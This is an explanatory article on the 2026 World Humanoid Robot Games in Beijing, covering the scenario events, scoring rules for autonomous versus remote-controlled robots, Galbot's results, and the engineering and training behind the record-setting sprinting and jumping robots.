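With *f* = 15 centimetres, *b* = 5 and *x* = 35, the robot can lift at most its own weight, however strong its motors are. Moving the bar 10 centimetres closer doubles that limit. To do well, a robot would therefore need to keep the bar close to its body. A heavy robot would have an advantage, which is a good reason to have two classes.

Table tennis was the best-controlled test of software at the Games. All 12 teams used the same model of robot, 1.73 metres tall, so none could win by building a faster machine, as the sprint teams did. Tang Minqin, head of the event's organising committee, told Zhang and Chen that the robots played without remote control, scripts or preset actions. The organisers added the event in June, giving teams less than three months to train.

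Tang said that a robot has about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path, choose a response and swing. A ball moving at about nine metres per second covers the length of the table in that time. If the robot misjudges the ball's speed by 0.3 metres per second, its predicted position for the ball will be off by nine centimetres after 0.3 seconds, more than half the width of a bat. Booster's 100 milliseconds for choosing a shot at goal would use a third of the 0.3 seconds before the arm started to move.

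Canadian Running's *Are you faster than the world's fastest robot?* (2025) lists table tennis among the sports at the first Games, but Zhang and Chen describe 2026 as the sport's debut. If table tennis was played in 2025, it was probably as a demonstration. The Canadian Running article also lists kickboxing, which the organisers did hold in 2025.

Lightweight kickboxing had a round of 32 in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Highlights of 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing* (2026). Kickboxing reportedly still allowed a human operator, despite the city's autonomy rule. Freestyle fighting, which Zhang and Chen treat as a separate competition, probably used autonomous robots. Zhang and Chen saw some fighters get up after a knockdown, fail to find their opponents and wander out of the arena, which a human operator could have prevented.

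Zhang and Chen saw robot fighters with broken arms and legs get up and carry on. But RTHK describes a boxing robot that stumbled sideways, folded over the ropes and hung there motionless until people lifted it away.

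## Household, shop and factory tasks

The scenario events began on 16 August 2026, six days before the opening ceremony, and some took place in real workplaces. Robots made beds in a Beijing hotel, shelved returned books in a library and, according to ThePrint, carried out a simulated emergency operation at a fire station. The tasks required hands, which X-Humanoid's sprinting robots didn't have, but much of the work could be done without legs.

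### From six events to 21

The first Games had six scenario events, two each in a mock factory, hospital and hotel. The July 2025 rulebook of the World Humanoid Robot Games Organizing Committee describes them:

| Event in 2025 | Task | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, moving materials | Carry two boxes to a rack | 15 min |
| Factory, arranging parts | Move engine valves from one tray to another | 15 min |
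| Hospital, picking medicines | Fill up to three prescriptions from shelves | 20 min |
| Hospital, unpacking medicines | Take pills out of blister packs and box them | 20 min |
| Hotel, greeting | Take up to five suitcases to room doors | 20 min |
| Hotel, cleaning | Open a door, bin the rubbish, close the door | 20 min |

The Robot Report also describes a warehouse contest in sorting mixed goods, which isn't in that rulebook, so the programme may have changed before the Games.

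In the first of these events, a robot had to move two boxes of engine valves, each weighing about 5 kilograms, from two carts to a rack a few metres away and then return to its starting point. The boxes went on the second and third levels of the rack in the first round, the fourth in the next, and the lowest and highest in the final. They fit loosely, with about five centimetres to spare on each side and eight above, and the slots sloped so that the boxes slid in under their own weight. A person could finish the job in a minute or two.

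The 2026 factory event started with a bigger version of the same job. Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, told China National Radio that robots first moved four boxes to shelves at different heights. They then picked out boxed, bagged, loose and bundled parts and put each kind in its own place. Finally, they pushed intake and exhaust valves into the matching holes in an engine's cylinder head, which requires millimetre accuracy.

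The hotel events changed even more. In 2025 the suitcases were empty and all the same size, and the room doors were stickers. In 2026 the robots worked in the Beijing Continental Grand Hotel, where a competitor complained of narrow corridors, according to *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026). They had 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock towels, slippers and water, clear the dirty linen and make the bed.

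Zhang and colleagues contrast single tasks with the continuous runs of up to 20 or 30 minutes that the 2026 events required. Robots had to do several different jobs in one run, with nobody resetting them in between. This was a bigger change from 2025 than the small increase in time limits, which had already been 15 or 20 minutes.

The 21 events covered nine settings. The organisers also introduced eight contests for robot hands, such as picking up beans with tweezers and weighing powder. It is unclear whether these count among the 21. If they do, only 13 tested longer workplace jobs.

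### Half points for remote control

Teams in the scenario events could still steer their robots, but they gave up half their points:

score = *w* × points earned, with *w* = 1 (fully autonomous) or *w* = 0.5 (remote-controlled).

Gong confirmed both weightings to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, and said the organisers wanted to make robots less dependent on human help. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives the same figures. In 2025 the committee multiplied autonomous scores by 1.5 and left remote-controlled ones unchanged, so a remote-controlled robot scored two thirds as much as an autonomous one for the same work.

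The organisers also became stricter about what counted as autonomous. In 2025 an autonomous team lost two points each time it sent its robot another command after the start. Tao reports that in the 2026 home event, the whole run counted as remote-controlled if a human intervened even once.

Asking for help could therefore lower a team's score. If a robot gets stuck with 100 points and would keep them by stopping, calling in an operator halves those points and any it earns afterwards. The team gains only if the robot finishes with more than 200 points before halving. Once the robot has 150 of the 300 available points, help can't raise its score, because even full marks would be halved to 150.

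Most teams chose remote control, according to Galbot, the Beijing company that won three of the events, although the weighting favored autonomy. In the home event, a perfect remote-controlled run was worth 150 points, and an autonomous robot could score more than that without attempting the laundry task. For a team seeking the best score, remote control made sense only if it expected its robot to earn less than half as many points alone as with an operator, before weighting.

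Some teams may have run out of time, because the organisers released the detailed rules for the new events only in June. But if Galbot is right about its rivals, their choice is better evidence of the general state of autonomy than the winners' medals.

### Charging three cars

In the charging event, a robot had 30 minutes to serve three vehicles, an average of ten minutes each. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the robot had to unplug the charging connector, charge the vehicle and return the connector to its original position. If the connector started in a holder, the robot had to take it out, plug it into the car, unplug it and put it back, for a total of 12 insertions and removals across the three vehicles.

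The robot has to position the plug to within a few millimetres of the socket. If its body is turned one degree from where its software places it, a hand 80 centimetres in front of it is 1.4 centimetres off. The map that kept Tiangong Ultra in its lane was accurate to within centimetres, which is too coarse for this. The robot has to watch the socket from close up and keep correcting its hand, often while the hand blocks part of the view. It also has to keep the plug straight, because a plug with half a millimetre of play that slides in by 30 millimetres will jam if it tilts by more than about one degree.

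Errors in position turn into forces as soon as the plug touches the car. A robot arm behaves roughly like a spring and pushes with a force of

*F* = *kx*,

where *x* is the distance between the hand's actual position and the position it is trying to reach, and *k* is the stiffness of the arm. A stiff arm, with *k* = 10 newtons per millimetre, pushes sideways with 50 newtons if it is five millimetres off, which may be enough to wedge the plug. With *k* = 0.5, the same error produces only 2.5 newtons, and the socket can guide the plug in.

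But an arm that soft is bad at pushing the plug in. If that takes 80 newtons, the arm has to aim 16 centimetres beyond the socket, and it will lunge forward if the plug slips. The software therefore has to make the arm soft sideways and stiff along the line of the plug, so it needs an estimate of which way the socket faces. The cable also pulls on the hand with a force that changes as the robot moves.

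Legged robots also have trouble keeping their balance when they push. A 60-kilogram robot that pushes with 80 newtons at a height of one metre shifts the point where the ground supports it about 14 centimetres towards its heels. That is probably farther than its feet reach behind its ankles, so it has to lean into the push or step back. A wide wheeled base avoids this. The 2025 rules allowed wheels in the scenario events, and in 2026 X-Humanoid entered all of these events with TianYi 2.0, a wheeled robot whose torso moves up and down.

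The city's report names no winner of the charging event and gives no scores or completion rates. Its only comment on an office event is that "many robots" could arrange nameplates, print documents and shred paper autonomously, which suggests that others could not.

### Housework with an interruption

The home event took place in a smart apartment in Beijing. Tao gives the points for each part:

| Part | Where | Points |
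|---|---|---|
| Tidying up | Living room | 75 |
| Folding clothes | Bedroom | 100 |
| Washing and hanging laundry | Bathroom and balcony | 125 |

Galbot said that during its run, its robot picked clutter off the floor and put it in a basket. It said the robot also recognised a wallet, carried it through a narrow doorway and left it in the right place in the living room, folded clothes, including trousers, and did the laundry. Robots lost points for collisions, dropping things and crossing the boundaries.

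During the run, a voice told the robot that there was a parcel to take in. The robot had to stop its chore, bring the parcel inside and then return to the chore. A robot that replays a fixed series of movements can't do this. To do it, a robot has to keep track of which jobs are finished and check whether the unfinished one has changed, because a half-folded shirt may have slid open.

Clothes are hard to handle even without interruptions. Six numbers describe a box's position and orientation, but a shirt can crumple in countless ways, usually with some of its corners hidden. A judge quoted in Xinhua's *Robot events in China highlight accelerating embodied intelligence innovation through industrial application* (2026) said that most robots could barely fold clothes in 2025, whereas in 2026 they all folded them into neat squares and then opened the wardrobe to put them away. The judge can't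 have been comparing results from the same event, because the home event was new in 2026 and none of the six events in the 2025 rulebook involved folding clothes.

The same article reports that only a few robots could use both arms together to put clothes on a hanger. The others probably lost many points for this, since the laundry was worth more than any other part.

Small error rates also matter more in long runs. If a robot completes each step with probability *p* and one failure ruins the run, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.95, it completes 20 steps only 36% of the time. If it detects every failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, it completes each step 99.75% of the time and all 20 steps 95% of the time. A robot that fails only 1% of its steps but can't retry completes all 20 steps 82% of the time.

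A second attempt is often harder than the first, because a dropped sock may land where the arm can't easily reach it. The robot has to detect the drop, find the object and plan a new way to pick it up. Reuters lists similar small mishaps that could decide the scenario events, such as a shifting package or a cable at the wrong angle.

### Galbot's three gold medals

Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events, and also took silver and bronze in retail. The company says its robots competed fully autonomously in all three events, using its own AI model, AstraBrain, to plan and carry out the work.

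In the restaurant event, a robot had to listen to a spoken order, take the right food from a heated cabinet with tongs, put it in a microwave, turn the timer dial and deliver a drink. Teams couldn't attach the tongs to the robot's hand, so it had to hold them and control how hard they squeezed. Xinhua reports that the timer had to be set to five minutes, and that teams lost points if it was off by more than a minute and could lose points for spilling too much of the drink. Galbot says its robot was the fastest, finishing in 6 minutes 55 seconds without a mistake.

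The retail event simulated a supermarket's night shift. The robot had 20 minutes to collect the items on a delivery order, find and refill a gap on the shelves, and return two misplaced products. The organisers varied the items ordered and the position of the gap, and could add products that looked like the right ones, so teams couldn't program a fixed route in advance.

Most of these details come from Galbot's press release announcing its medals on the last day of the Games, 美通社's *夺冠率100%！* (2026). Its reported score of 305 points in the home event gives some support to its claim of autonomy. With the half weighting for runs that aren't autonomous, even a perfect run would have earned only about 150 points, so if the score is right, the referees must have accepted the run as autonomous.

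The score is slightly above the 300 points in Tao's breakdown, yet Galbot calls it close to full marks. There was probably a speed bonus, as in several of the 2025 events, where the fastest team could earn ten extra points. Galbot says it was both the fastest and the highest-scoring team.

Galbot also says that the organisers made teams repeat their skills on site to rule out cheating, with up to five attempts allowed, and that its robot got full marks on the first. The repeat test is a useful check against hidden remote control or a lucky run, but it doesn't show how well the robot would do in a different apartment.

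Outside these three events, there are few results to go on:

| Event | Reported result | Reported field |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Galbot, 305 points | 38 teams at the start (Tao); 16 teams (Galbot) |
| Restaurant | Galbot, 6 min 55 s | Not reported |
| Retail | Galbot took all three medals; no scores | Not reported |
| Power-tool assembly (hand contest) | Linkerbot won, according to Xinhua; no score | Not reported |
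| Hotel | No winner or scores reported | More than 10 teams |
| Charging | No winner or scores reported | Not reported |

The two figures for the home event may refer to different rounds, with 16 of the 38 teams reaching the final. The news reports give no completion rates for any of these events. They also leave out the losing teams' scores, so there's no way to tell how close the competition was.

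### Why running was easier to master

A running robot repeats nearly the same stride on a hard, level floor. Engineers can simulate that floor well and reward the software for speed, which is easy to measure. Cloth, cables and soft packaging are much harder to simulate, so robots that handle them need more practice on real objects, which is slow and expensive.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told Xinhua that a model trained on enough data can succeed almost 100% of the time in controlled settings, but its performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. He called this the industry's biggest bottleneck. He would consider a robot a breakthrough if it could do about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place from simple spoken or written instructions, and he expects this within two to ten years.

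By that standard, the scenario events were a partial test. The organisers moved objects and interrupted the work, but teams knew the type of task in advance. In 2025, teams could also map the site before competing.

Wang He, Galbot's founder and chief technology officer, also says that unfamiliar settings remain difficult, because collecting data for them is still a bottleneck and the costs are hard to justify. Galbot told Qianlong, a Beijing news site, that one of its responses is to train on failed and low-quality attempts as well as good ones. This could help a model recover from mistakes, since one trained only on successes has no examples of doing so.

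The robots' hands are also a mechanical weakness. Beijing News reports that the weightlifting champion in the heavyweight class, for robots weighing 40 to 80 kilograms, lifted 16 kilograms. The robot had to grip the bar with its fingers and hold it up for two seconds. It lifted at most 40% of its own weight, while the best human lifters put more than twice theirs overhead.

Wen Han, an engineer on the winning team, said the robot's hand was its most fragile part under load. The team changed the robot's training so that its arms would avoid positions that might force the hand apart.

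### Are the contests a useful test?

Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University and co-founder of the warehouse-robot maker Agility Robotics, told AP that true progress will be measured in warehouses and factories, where humanoids work autonomously for hours and produce economic value. Some robot makers in Beijing made similar points. Yu Chao, chief executive of Lumos Robotics, told Reuters that running and jumping alone do not improve efficiency, though he thought the Games could help improve hardware. Hua Rong of Zeroth, another robot maker, said the real test was whether a robot solved its users' problems after they bought it.

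Developers say the Games give them a public place to find out what goes wrong. Jiang and Baptista quote Wang He, who expected the Games to help teams improve their technology and to show what it could do autonomously. Liu Rujie of Fujitsu's Chinese research arm said the outdoor park event, where robots looked for banned items such as camping stoves and reminded visitors of the rules, let his team compare its simulations with real conditions and collect data to improve its software.

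None of this contradicts Hurst, because a team can learn a lot from a contest that doesn't prove its robot is worth buying. Liu Weiliang of Beijing's economy bureau went further, telling Xinhua that performance in the events is evidence of commercial viability, with no need to rebuild the same test afterwards. His bureau wants the results to lead to sales. Zheng and Yang report that the organisers consulted potential users in retail, hospitality and other sectors when designing the tasks. That makes the tasks more relevant to buyers, but one good run still doesn't show how reliable a robot is.

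The main problem is the small number of runs. If a robot completes *n* runs without failing, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* (for large *n*). Showing that it fails less than once in 100 runs would take about 300 runs without a failure, or 150 hours at half an hour each. Two successful runs, such as a final and a repeat check, would not be enough to rule out a failure rate of 75% at the same confidence level.

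Some companies already report figures closer to what Hurst has in mind. Robotera told Zheng and Yang that its robots work around the clock in some logistics centres, at about 85% of human efficiency. At that rate, a robot working for 24 hours would do about as much as two and a half people working eight-hour shifts.

Galbot's wheeled robots work in nearly 100 pharmacies and have handled more than a million orders, according to Qianlong. That is roughly 10,000 orders per pharmacy, or about 27 a day if the robots have worked there for a year on average. Both sets of figures come from the companies, and neither includes how often a robot fails or a person has to step in.

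The organisers could supply some of that missing information for the scenario events by publishing every team's full score sheet, including deductions. Potential buyers could then see which tasks most robots still fail and how many teams needed an operator to complete them. Galbot's account reproduces part of the score sheet for the restaurant final to show how the 0.5 weighting worked.

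## How the record-setting robots were built

X-Humanoid hasn't published a full specification for the Tiangong Ultra that set the 2026 records. Its engineers have described the main changes in interviews, mostly without numbers, and some news outlets have used old figures instead. IT之家's *39.70s！北京人形天工Ultra打破人类400米记录，夺得比赛第一* (2026) lists the robot's top speed as 12 kilometres per hour, although the robot averaged 36 kilometres per hour in the 400 metre race the article covers.

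### Tiangong Ultra in 2025 and 2026

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | about 1.8 m | 1.8 m in most reports, possibly taller |
| Weight | 52 or 55 kg | Lighter, but no figure |
| Leg length | Not published | Not published |
| Peak torque of hips, knees and ankles | about 300 N·m | about 800 N·m |
| Motor power | Not published | Higher, but no figure |
| Battery | Capacity not published | High discharge rate; capacity not published |
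| Cooling | Not published | 30% more effective |
| Speed | Top speed of 3.3 m/s in April | Average of 11.57 m/s over 100 m |

In an interview that iFeng published on the day of the sprint final, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, Tang Jian, said the 2026 robot was lighter. It may also be taller. *8.64秒之后，广东人形机器人剑指“10万台”* (沈, 2026) reports that extra height had raised the robot's centre of gravity, though other outlets still give its height as 1.8 metres.

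The biggest published change is in the actuators, the units of motor, gearing and electronics that drive the joints. 沈 reports that their peak torque, or turning force, rose to 800 newton-metres from about 300 in the previous generation, presumably the 2025 robot. 沈 is the only source for both figures. Han Gang of X-Humanoid told Beijing News that the joints had enough torque for a small electric car, but that is hard to interpret without knowing the car's gearing.

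Guo Yijie of X-Humanoid told Beijing News that joint torque and speed had both risen and that the motors were more powerful. The company must have done more than change the gears, because a lower gear that doubles a joint's torque also halves its speed.

The high jump gives an idea of what the extra torque was worth. In the earlier estimate, the robot pushed off with 6.6 times its weight, or about 1,780 newtons per leg for a 55-kilogram robot. If its knees were 25 centimetres in front of the line of that force, each knee needed a torque of

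1,780 N × 0.25 m = 445 N·m.

A 300 newton-metre knee could have supported a push of only 4.4 times the robot's weight. The centre of mass rises by (*F*/*W* − 1)*s*, where *F* is the force on the ground, *W* is the robot's weight and *s* is the length of the push-off. A half-metre push-off would therefore give a rise of 1.7 metres instead of 2.8. The model is crude because the knee's leverage changes as the leg straightens, but it suggests that the older joints could not have produced the winning jump.

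The motors also need a battery that can supply a lot of power. Engineers measure discharge rate in multiples of C, where 1C empties a full battery in an hour and 50C empties it in 72 seconds. In a promotional article on China.com, X-Humanoid's supplier Grepow advertised robot batteries rated from 1C to 50C and special versions that can sustain 70C. The article didn't give the rating of Tiangong Ultra's battery.

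If the motors and electronics waste a third of the energy, a jump that takes 13 kilowatts draws about 20 kilowatts from the battery. A 0.4 kilowatt-hour pack, which might weigh three kilograms, could supply that at a discharge rate of 50C. At 5C, the robot would need a four kilowatt-hour pack weighing roughly 20 kilograms. A high discharge rate therefore saves weight in short events, where the robot needs little energy in total.

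The better cooling probably mattered less to the records, because a sprint ends before heat limits the motors' torque. Heat rises with the square of torque, so the 30% improvement that 沈 reports would let a hot motor sustain about 14% more torque (√1.3 ≈ 1.14).

### Honor's Lightning and other fast robots

In April 2026, Honor's robot Lightning had legs 95 centimetres long. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, told PBS that the team had modelled them on outstanding human athletes. Yicai's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026) gives the robot's peak joint torque as 400 newton-metres and reports that a pump moved more than four litres of coolant a minute. If the coolant is mostly water and warms by 10 degrees as it passes the motors, that flow carries away about 2.8 kilowatts of heat.

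For the Games, Honor lengthened Lightning's legs to 1.05 metres, changed the ratio of thigh to lower leg, lightened the structure and increased the torque of the joints, according to 凤凰网科技's *荣耀人形机器人“闪电”百米测试跑出9秒32，超人类世界纪录* (2026). Lightning's torque in August was therefore presumably above 400 newton-metres, although iFeng still reported 400, and the old leg length, during the Games.

| Robot | Height | Weight | Leg length | Peak joint torque | Top speed |
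|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, August 2026 | about 1.8 m | – | – | 800 N·m | – |
| Lightning, April 2026 | 1.69 m | – | 0.95 m | 400 N·m | – |
| Lightning, August 2026 | – | – | 1.05 m | above 400 N·m | 14.5 m/s |
| Unitree "Superman" | – | – | 0.85 m | – | 12.66 m/s |
| Bolt, February 2026 | 1.75 m | 75 kg | – | – | 10 m/s |
| Tiangong Omni | 1.35 m | 39 kg | – | – | – |
| Tiangong 3.0 | 1.69 m | 62 kg | – | 400 N·m | – |

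Unitree developed Superman in just over three months, according to Yicai. Zhejiang University and the Shanghai company JingShi Technology built Bolt and called it the world's fastest full-size running robot, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026). Tiangong 3.0 is X-Humanoid's general-purpose model. Based on the figures in Humanoid Guide's *Welcome, Tien Kung 3.0 Humanoid Robot!*, it would weigh about 75 kilograms if it were enlarged to 1.8 metres in the same proportions, about 20 kilograms more than Tiangong Ultra weighed in 2025.

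Guo told Beijing Daily that Tiangong Ultra accelerated slightly more slowly than Lightning on the opening night but had a higher top speed. If Lightning came close to its practice peak of 14.5 metres per second that night, Tiangong Ultra may have exceeded that speed, and the 8.64-second time would have depended more on top speed than the sprint estimates suggested.

### Removing joints and moving the weight up

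Scott Walter of RoboStrategy told Live Science that the builders had removed many degrees of freedom (the independent ways in which joints can move) from the shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles, and had left out wrists and hands. He said they had also moved weight from the ends of the limbs towards the body. Tang confirmed to Beijing News that X-Humanoid had lightened the lower legs by using aluminium and magnesium alloys and moving the heavier joints upwards.

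X-Humanoid hasn't listed the joints it removed. 沈 gives Tiangong Ultra up to 42 degrees of freedom, which is hard to reconcile with Walter's description. A humanoid typically has about 12 in its legs, 14 in its arms and a few in its waist and head, so 42 would normally include fingers. Without hands or wrists, the total would be nearer 25. Gasgoo's *Beijing* gives 42 for two earlier general-purpose Tiangong models, so 沈's figure may come from one of those.

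Removing a joint also removes its motor, gearbox, sensors and wiring, and the parts that supported it can then be lighter. This reduces the force the legs must produce by more than the weight removed, because a sprinting robot is in the air for much of each stride and must push with more than its weight while it is on the ground. If a foot is on the ground 40% of the time, the average push during contact is 2.5 times the robot's weight, and three kilograms of hands and wrists would add 74 newtons to it.

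Where the remaining weight sits matters as well. A leg's resistance to being swung is its moment of inertia, *I*. For a small part of mass *m* at a distance *r* from the hip,

*I* = *mr*²,

and the leg's total is the sum over its parts. Because the distance is squared, a motor at the ankle is four times as hard to swing as the same motor halfway up the leg.

The next table shows a hypothetical 7-kilogram leg before and after its designers move two motors higher up the leg and connect them to their joints with rods or belts. The table treats each part as a point mass.

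| Part | Mass | Distance from hip, before | *I*, before | Distance from hip, after | *I*, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip motor and thigh | 3 kg | 0.15 m | 0.07 kg·m² | 0.15 m | 0.07 kg·m² |
| Knee motor | 2 kg | 0.45 m | 0.41 kg·m² | 0.10 m | 0.02 kg·m² |
| Ankle motor | 1 kg | 0.85 m | 0.72 kg·m² | 0.40 m | 0.16 kg·m² |
| Lower leg and foot | 1 kg | 0.80 m | 0.64 kg·m² | 0.80 m | 0.64 kg·m² |
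| Whole leg | 7 kg | | 1.84 kg·m² | | 0.89 kg·m² |

The leg weighs the same but is half as hard to swing. If it swings 40 degrees forwards and back, two and a half times a second, its peak angular acceleration is about 173 radians per second squared. The hip must supply a torque equal to that acceleration times *I*, which is 317 newton-metres before the change and 153 after it. A 300 newton-metre hip could not swing the first leg this fast, but would need only about half its torque for the second. A real runner also folds its knee as the leg comes forward, which brings the foot closer to the hip and lowers both figures.

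The same formula shows why Honor's longer legs are harder to swing. Lengthening a leg from 95 centimetres to 1.05 metres makes each step about 11% longer if the leg swings through the same angle, but raises the moment of inertia by 22% if the weight is spread in the same way. To benefit from the extra length, Honor had to make the legs lighter or the joints stronger, and it did both.

Light legs also reduce the need to swing the arms. Swinging a leg forward tends to twist the body, and human runners counter this by swinging their arms. Guo said Tiangong Ultra uses its waist instead. Tang said Tiangong Omni's face-covering run was faster because the robot used its waist more and its arms less. If the arms hardly need to swing, the builders lose little by making them short and simple.

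### One model for running and jumping

The running and jumping robots were different machines of the same model, the Tiangong Ultra. Xinhua reports that the team had adapted the software and cooling to each event. Guo told Beijing Daily that the joints were basically the same on both, except that X-Humanoid had altered the waist. A runner's waist needs to rotate to balance the legs, while the jumper had an extra joint that let its upper body tilt forwards and back.

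A trunk that can bend forward helps a robot jump in the same way that swinging its arms does. The robot can bend over in the crouch and throw its upper body upwards during the push, so the waist motor adds to the work done by the legs.

### How the robots learned to run

X-Humanoid's engineers trained their robots to run instead of programming each stride by hand. Tang described a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. The team first records people running, jumping or dancing. The software then repeats those movements, keeping some human features and replacing others with ones that earn more reward.

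X-Humanoid hasn't published its reward or its training code, so the steps below describe common practice in the field, which its own method probably resembles:

1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, with the right masses, joint limits and motor strengths.
2. A neural network, called the policy, receives the joint angles, their speeds and the tilt of the body, and returns a target angle for each joint. It does this dozens of times a second.
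3. Thousands of simulated copies run at once. The program rewards them for speed and for resembling the recorded movement, and penalises falls, wasted energy and violent motion.
4. The program adjusts the network so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely, and repeats the process many times.
5. Engineers vary the friction, masses and delays in the simulation, so that the policy doesn't depend on details that differ on the real robot.
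6. They load the finished policy onto the robot and correct what goes wrong.

The policy's target angles don't move the joints directly. A faster control loop usually turns them into torques with a rule such as

*τ* = *k*(*q*\* − *q*) − *dω*,

where *q*\* is the target angle, *q* the actual angle and *ω* the speed of the joint. The stiffness *k* sets how hard the joint pulls towards its target, and the damping *d* stops it overshooting. Tang said X-Humanoid has to tune stiffness and damping finely for each robot body. This is one reason a policy that runs well on Tiangong Ultra can't simply move to Omni.

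Tang also said Tiangong Ultra runs with its body lower to reduce resistance. Air drag rises with the square of speed, so it was about ten times as large in the 2026 final as in the robot's winning run of 2025. For a robot with the frontal area of a person, drag would have grown from roughly 4 newtons to 40, enough to be worth reducing.

Keeping a robot in its lane is a separate task from making it run. In 2025 operators steered the remote-controlled robots and also helped them balance, according to an X-Humanoid representative quoted in People's Daily. In 2026 Tiangong Ultra used its map of the hall, while Honor relied on cameras alone in the 100 metres. Gao Shiming of Honor told Shen that the company had added cameras at Lightning's hips to stop it drifting off its line. In both systems, the navigation software only has to give the running policy a direction.

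X-Humanoid told China Securities Journal that it built software for the obstacle race that maps the height of the ground ahead and picks out the parts that matter for the robot's next steps. A robot can run on a flat track without this software.

Research groups are also trying to train one policy for many movements. In March 2026, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence unveiled OmniXtreme, which learns in two stages and performs backflips, martial arts kicks and dozens of other movements with a single algorithm, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). X-Humanoid instead tuned its software for each race at the Games.

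### "Barely humanoid"

Walter called the record-setting robots "barely humanoid". He thinks their makers won mostly by optimising the machinery for one task, and that building a general-purpose robot is much harder. RoboStrategy invests in robotics companies, so he has a professional interest in how people judge these machines. It isn't obvious how that would bias him, because a fund that benefits from enthusiasm for robots has little reason to belittle them unless it has invested in the winners' competitors.

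His description of the design is consistent with what X-Humanoid has said. Liu Hangxin, an assistant professor at Peking University, made much the same point to Beijing Daily, saying designers could make a robot outperform people at any single task. Liu is unlikely to be biased against the robots, since Peking University jointly entered the Tianjiao team that won the sprint.

Even among the sprinters, at least one robot could stop without crashing, contrary to Walter's complaint. A Lightning ran 8.83 seconds in the sprint final and then stood steadily, according to 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026). Although that article also promotes Honor's phones, its account is consistent with AP's report that helpers carried off *almost* all the finalists.

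One result seems to contradict the charge of specialisation. Shenzhen News reports that Tianjiao used a Tiangong Ultra to win a new five-task event in 7 minutes 38 seconds. The robot ran, carried a load, handed over an object, grasped a target and weaved around obstacles, all autonomously. A robot without hands couldn't do most of these tasks. Beijing News had reported beforehand that X-Humanoid would enter Tiangong 3.0, so Shenzhen News probably named the wrong model. If Shenzhen News was right, the robot must have had different arms than the sprinters had.

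X-Humanoid's entries also support Walter's view. The company used four models, including a wheeled one for indoor work, across more than 40 events. It would have had little reason to do this if its fastest robot were also good at everything else.

The makers argue that parts and skills from the sprinting robots will carry over to other uses, though they don't claim that a sprinter could work in a factory. Du said Honor might use its liquid cooling and structural reliability in industrial machines, and compared the races to the competitions that helped the early car industry develop. Guo told Beijing Daily that a robot with good control of its body would at first be like a car that anyone can drive, and would become like a self-driving car once it had a better "brain".

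Cooling and stronger joints are the most convincing examples of technology that could also help working robots, because a robot that lifts boxes all day also has to get rid of heat. Lighter limbs should help too, at least for walking, but much of the weight saving came from leaving out hands, which a working robot needs. In *Robot athletes break human records, heralding embodied AI revolution* (2026), Guo said the real challenge was to turn peak performance into consistent reliability, and listed structural fatigue, joint cooling and drivetrain durability as unsolved problems.

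### What explains the gain since 2025

The increase from 280 to 666 teams explains very little of the improvement directly. If the robots' speeds followed a bell curve, it would raise the expected top speed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Competition may have helped in another way, because X-Humanoid now had a fast new rival in Honor. Honor's team was only a year old in April, according to Caixin Global (2026), and had already run 40,000 tests over 3,000 kilometres, or 75 metres per test on average.

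Specialisation explains part of the speed but less of the improvement, because Tiangong Ultra was already X-Humanoid's running model in 2025. Tiangong Omni provides a useful comparison. Tang calls it a general-purpose small robot, and at the World Robot Conference it crawled along the floor to demonstrate its use in tight spaces. Similar bodies tend to run at speeds proportional to the square root of their size, so Omni's 8.76 metres per second over 400 metres would correspond to

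8.76 × √(1.8/1.35) = 10.1 m/s

for a robot as tall as Tiangong Ultra, which averaged 10.48. The difference is only 4%. X-Humanoid may have stripped down the Omni that raced, which would weaken the comparison, but on these figures most of Tiangong Ultra's advantage over its smaller relative was its height.

The effects of hardware and training are harder to separate. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Smithsonian magazine after the April half-marathon that the results reflected the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance. The history of robots trained to run supports his view. In 2022 Oregon State's Cassie, a pair of robotic legs with no arms, ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds using a policy trained in simulation. Three years later the best humanoids at the Games still took about 20 seconds. Joints then became much stronger,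 and the best time fell to 8.64 seconds within a year.

The best evidence that training made the robots faster comes from Unitree's H1, which averaged about 5 metres per second in the 2025 semi-finals and reached a peak of 10 in testing by the following April. If the hardware was much the same, better software accounts for most of that gain, though Unitree may have rebuilt the robot and kept the name. Tiangong Ultra went from 7 metres per second to more than 10 in the month before the Games, which also suggests better training, since a month is enough time to retrain a policy but little time to design new joints.

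Stronger joints and lighter legs are still the best explanation for Tiangong Ultra's overall gain. A policy can't get more torque from the motors than they can produce, and the rough estimates above put both the sprint and the high jump near or beyond the limits of 300 newton-metre joints. Training probably determined how much of the new strength the robot could use without falling.
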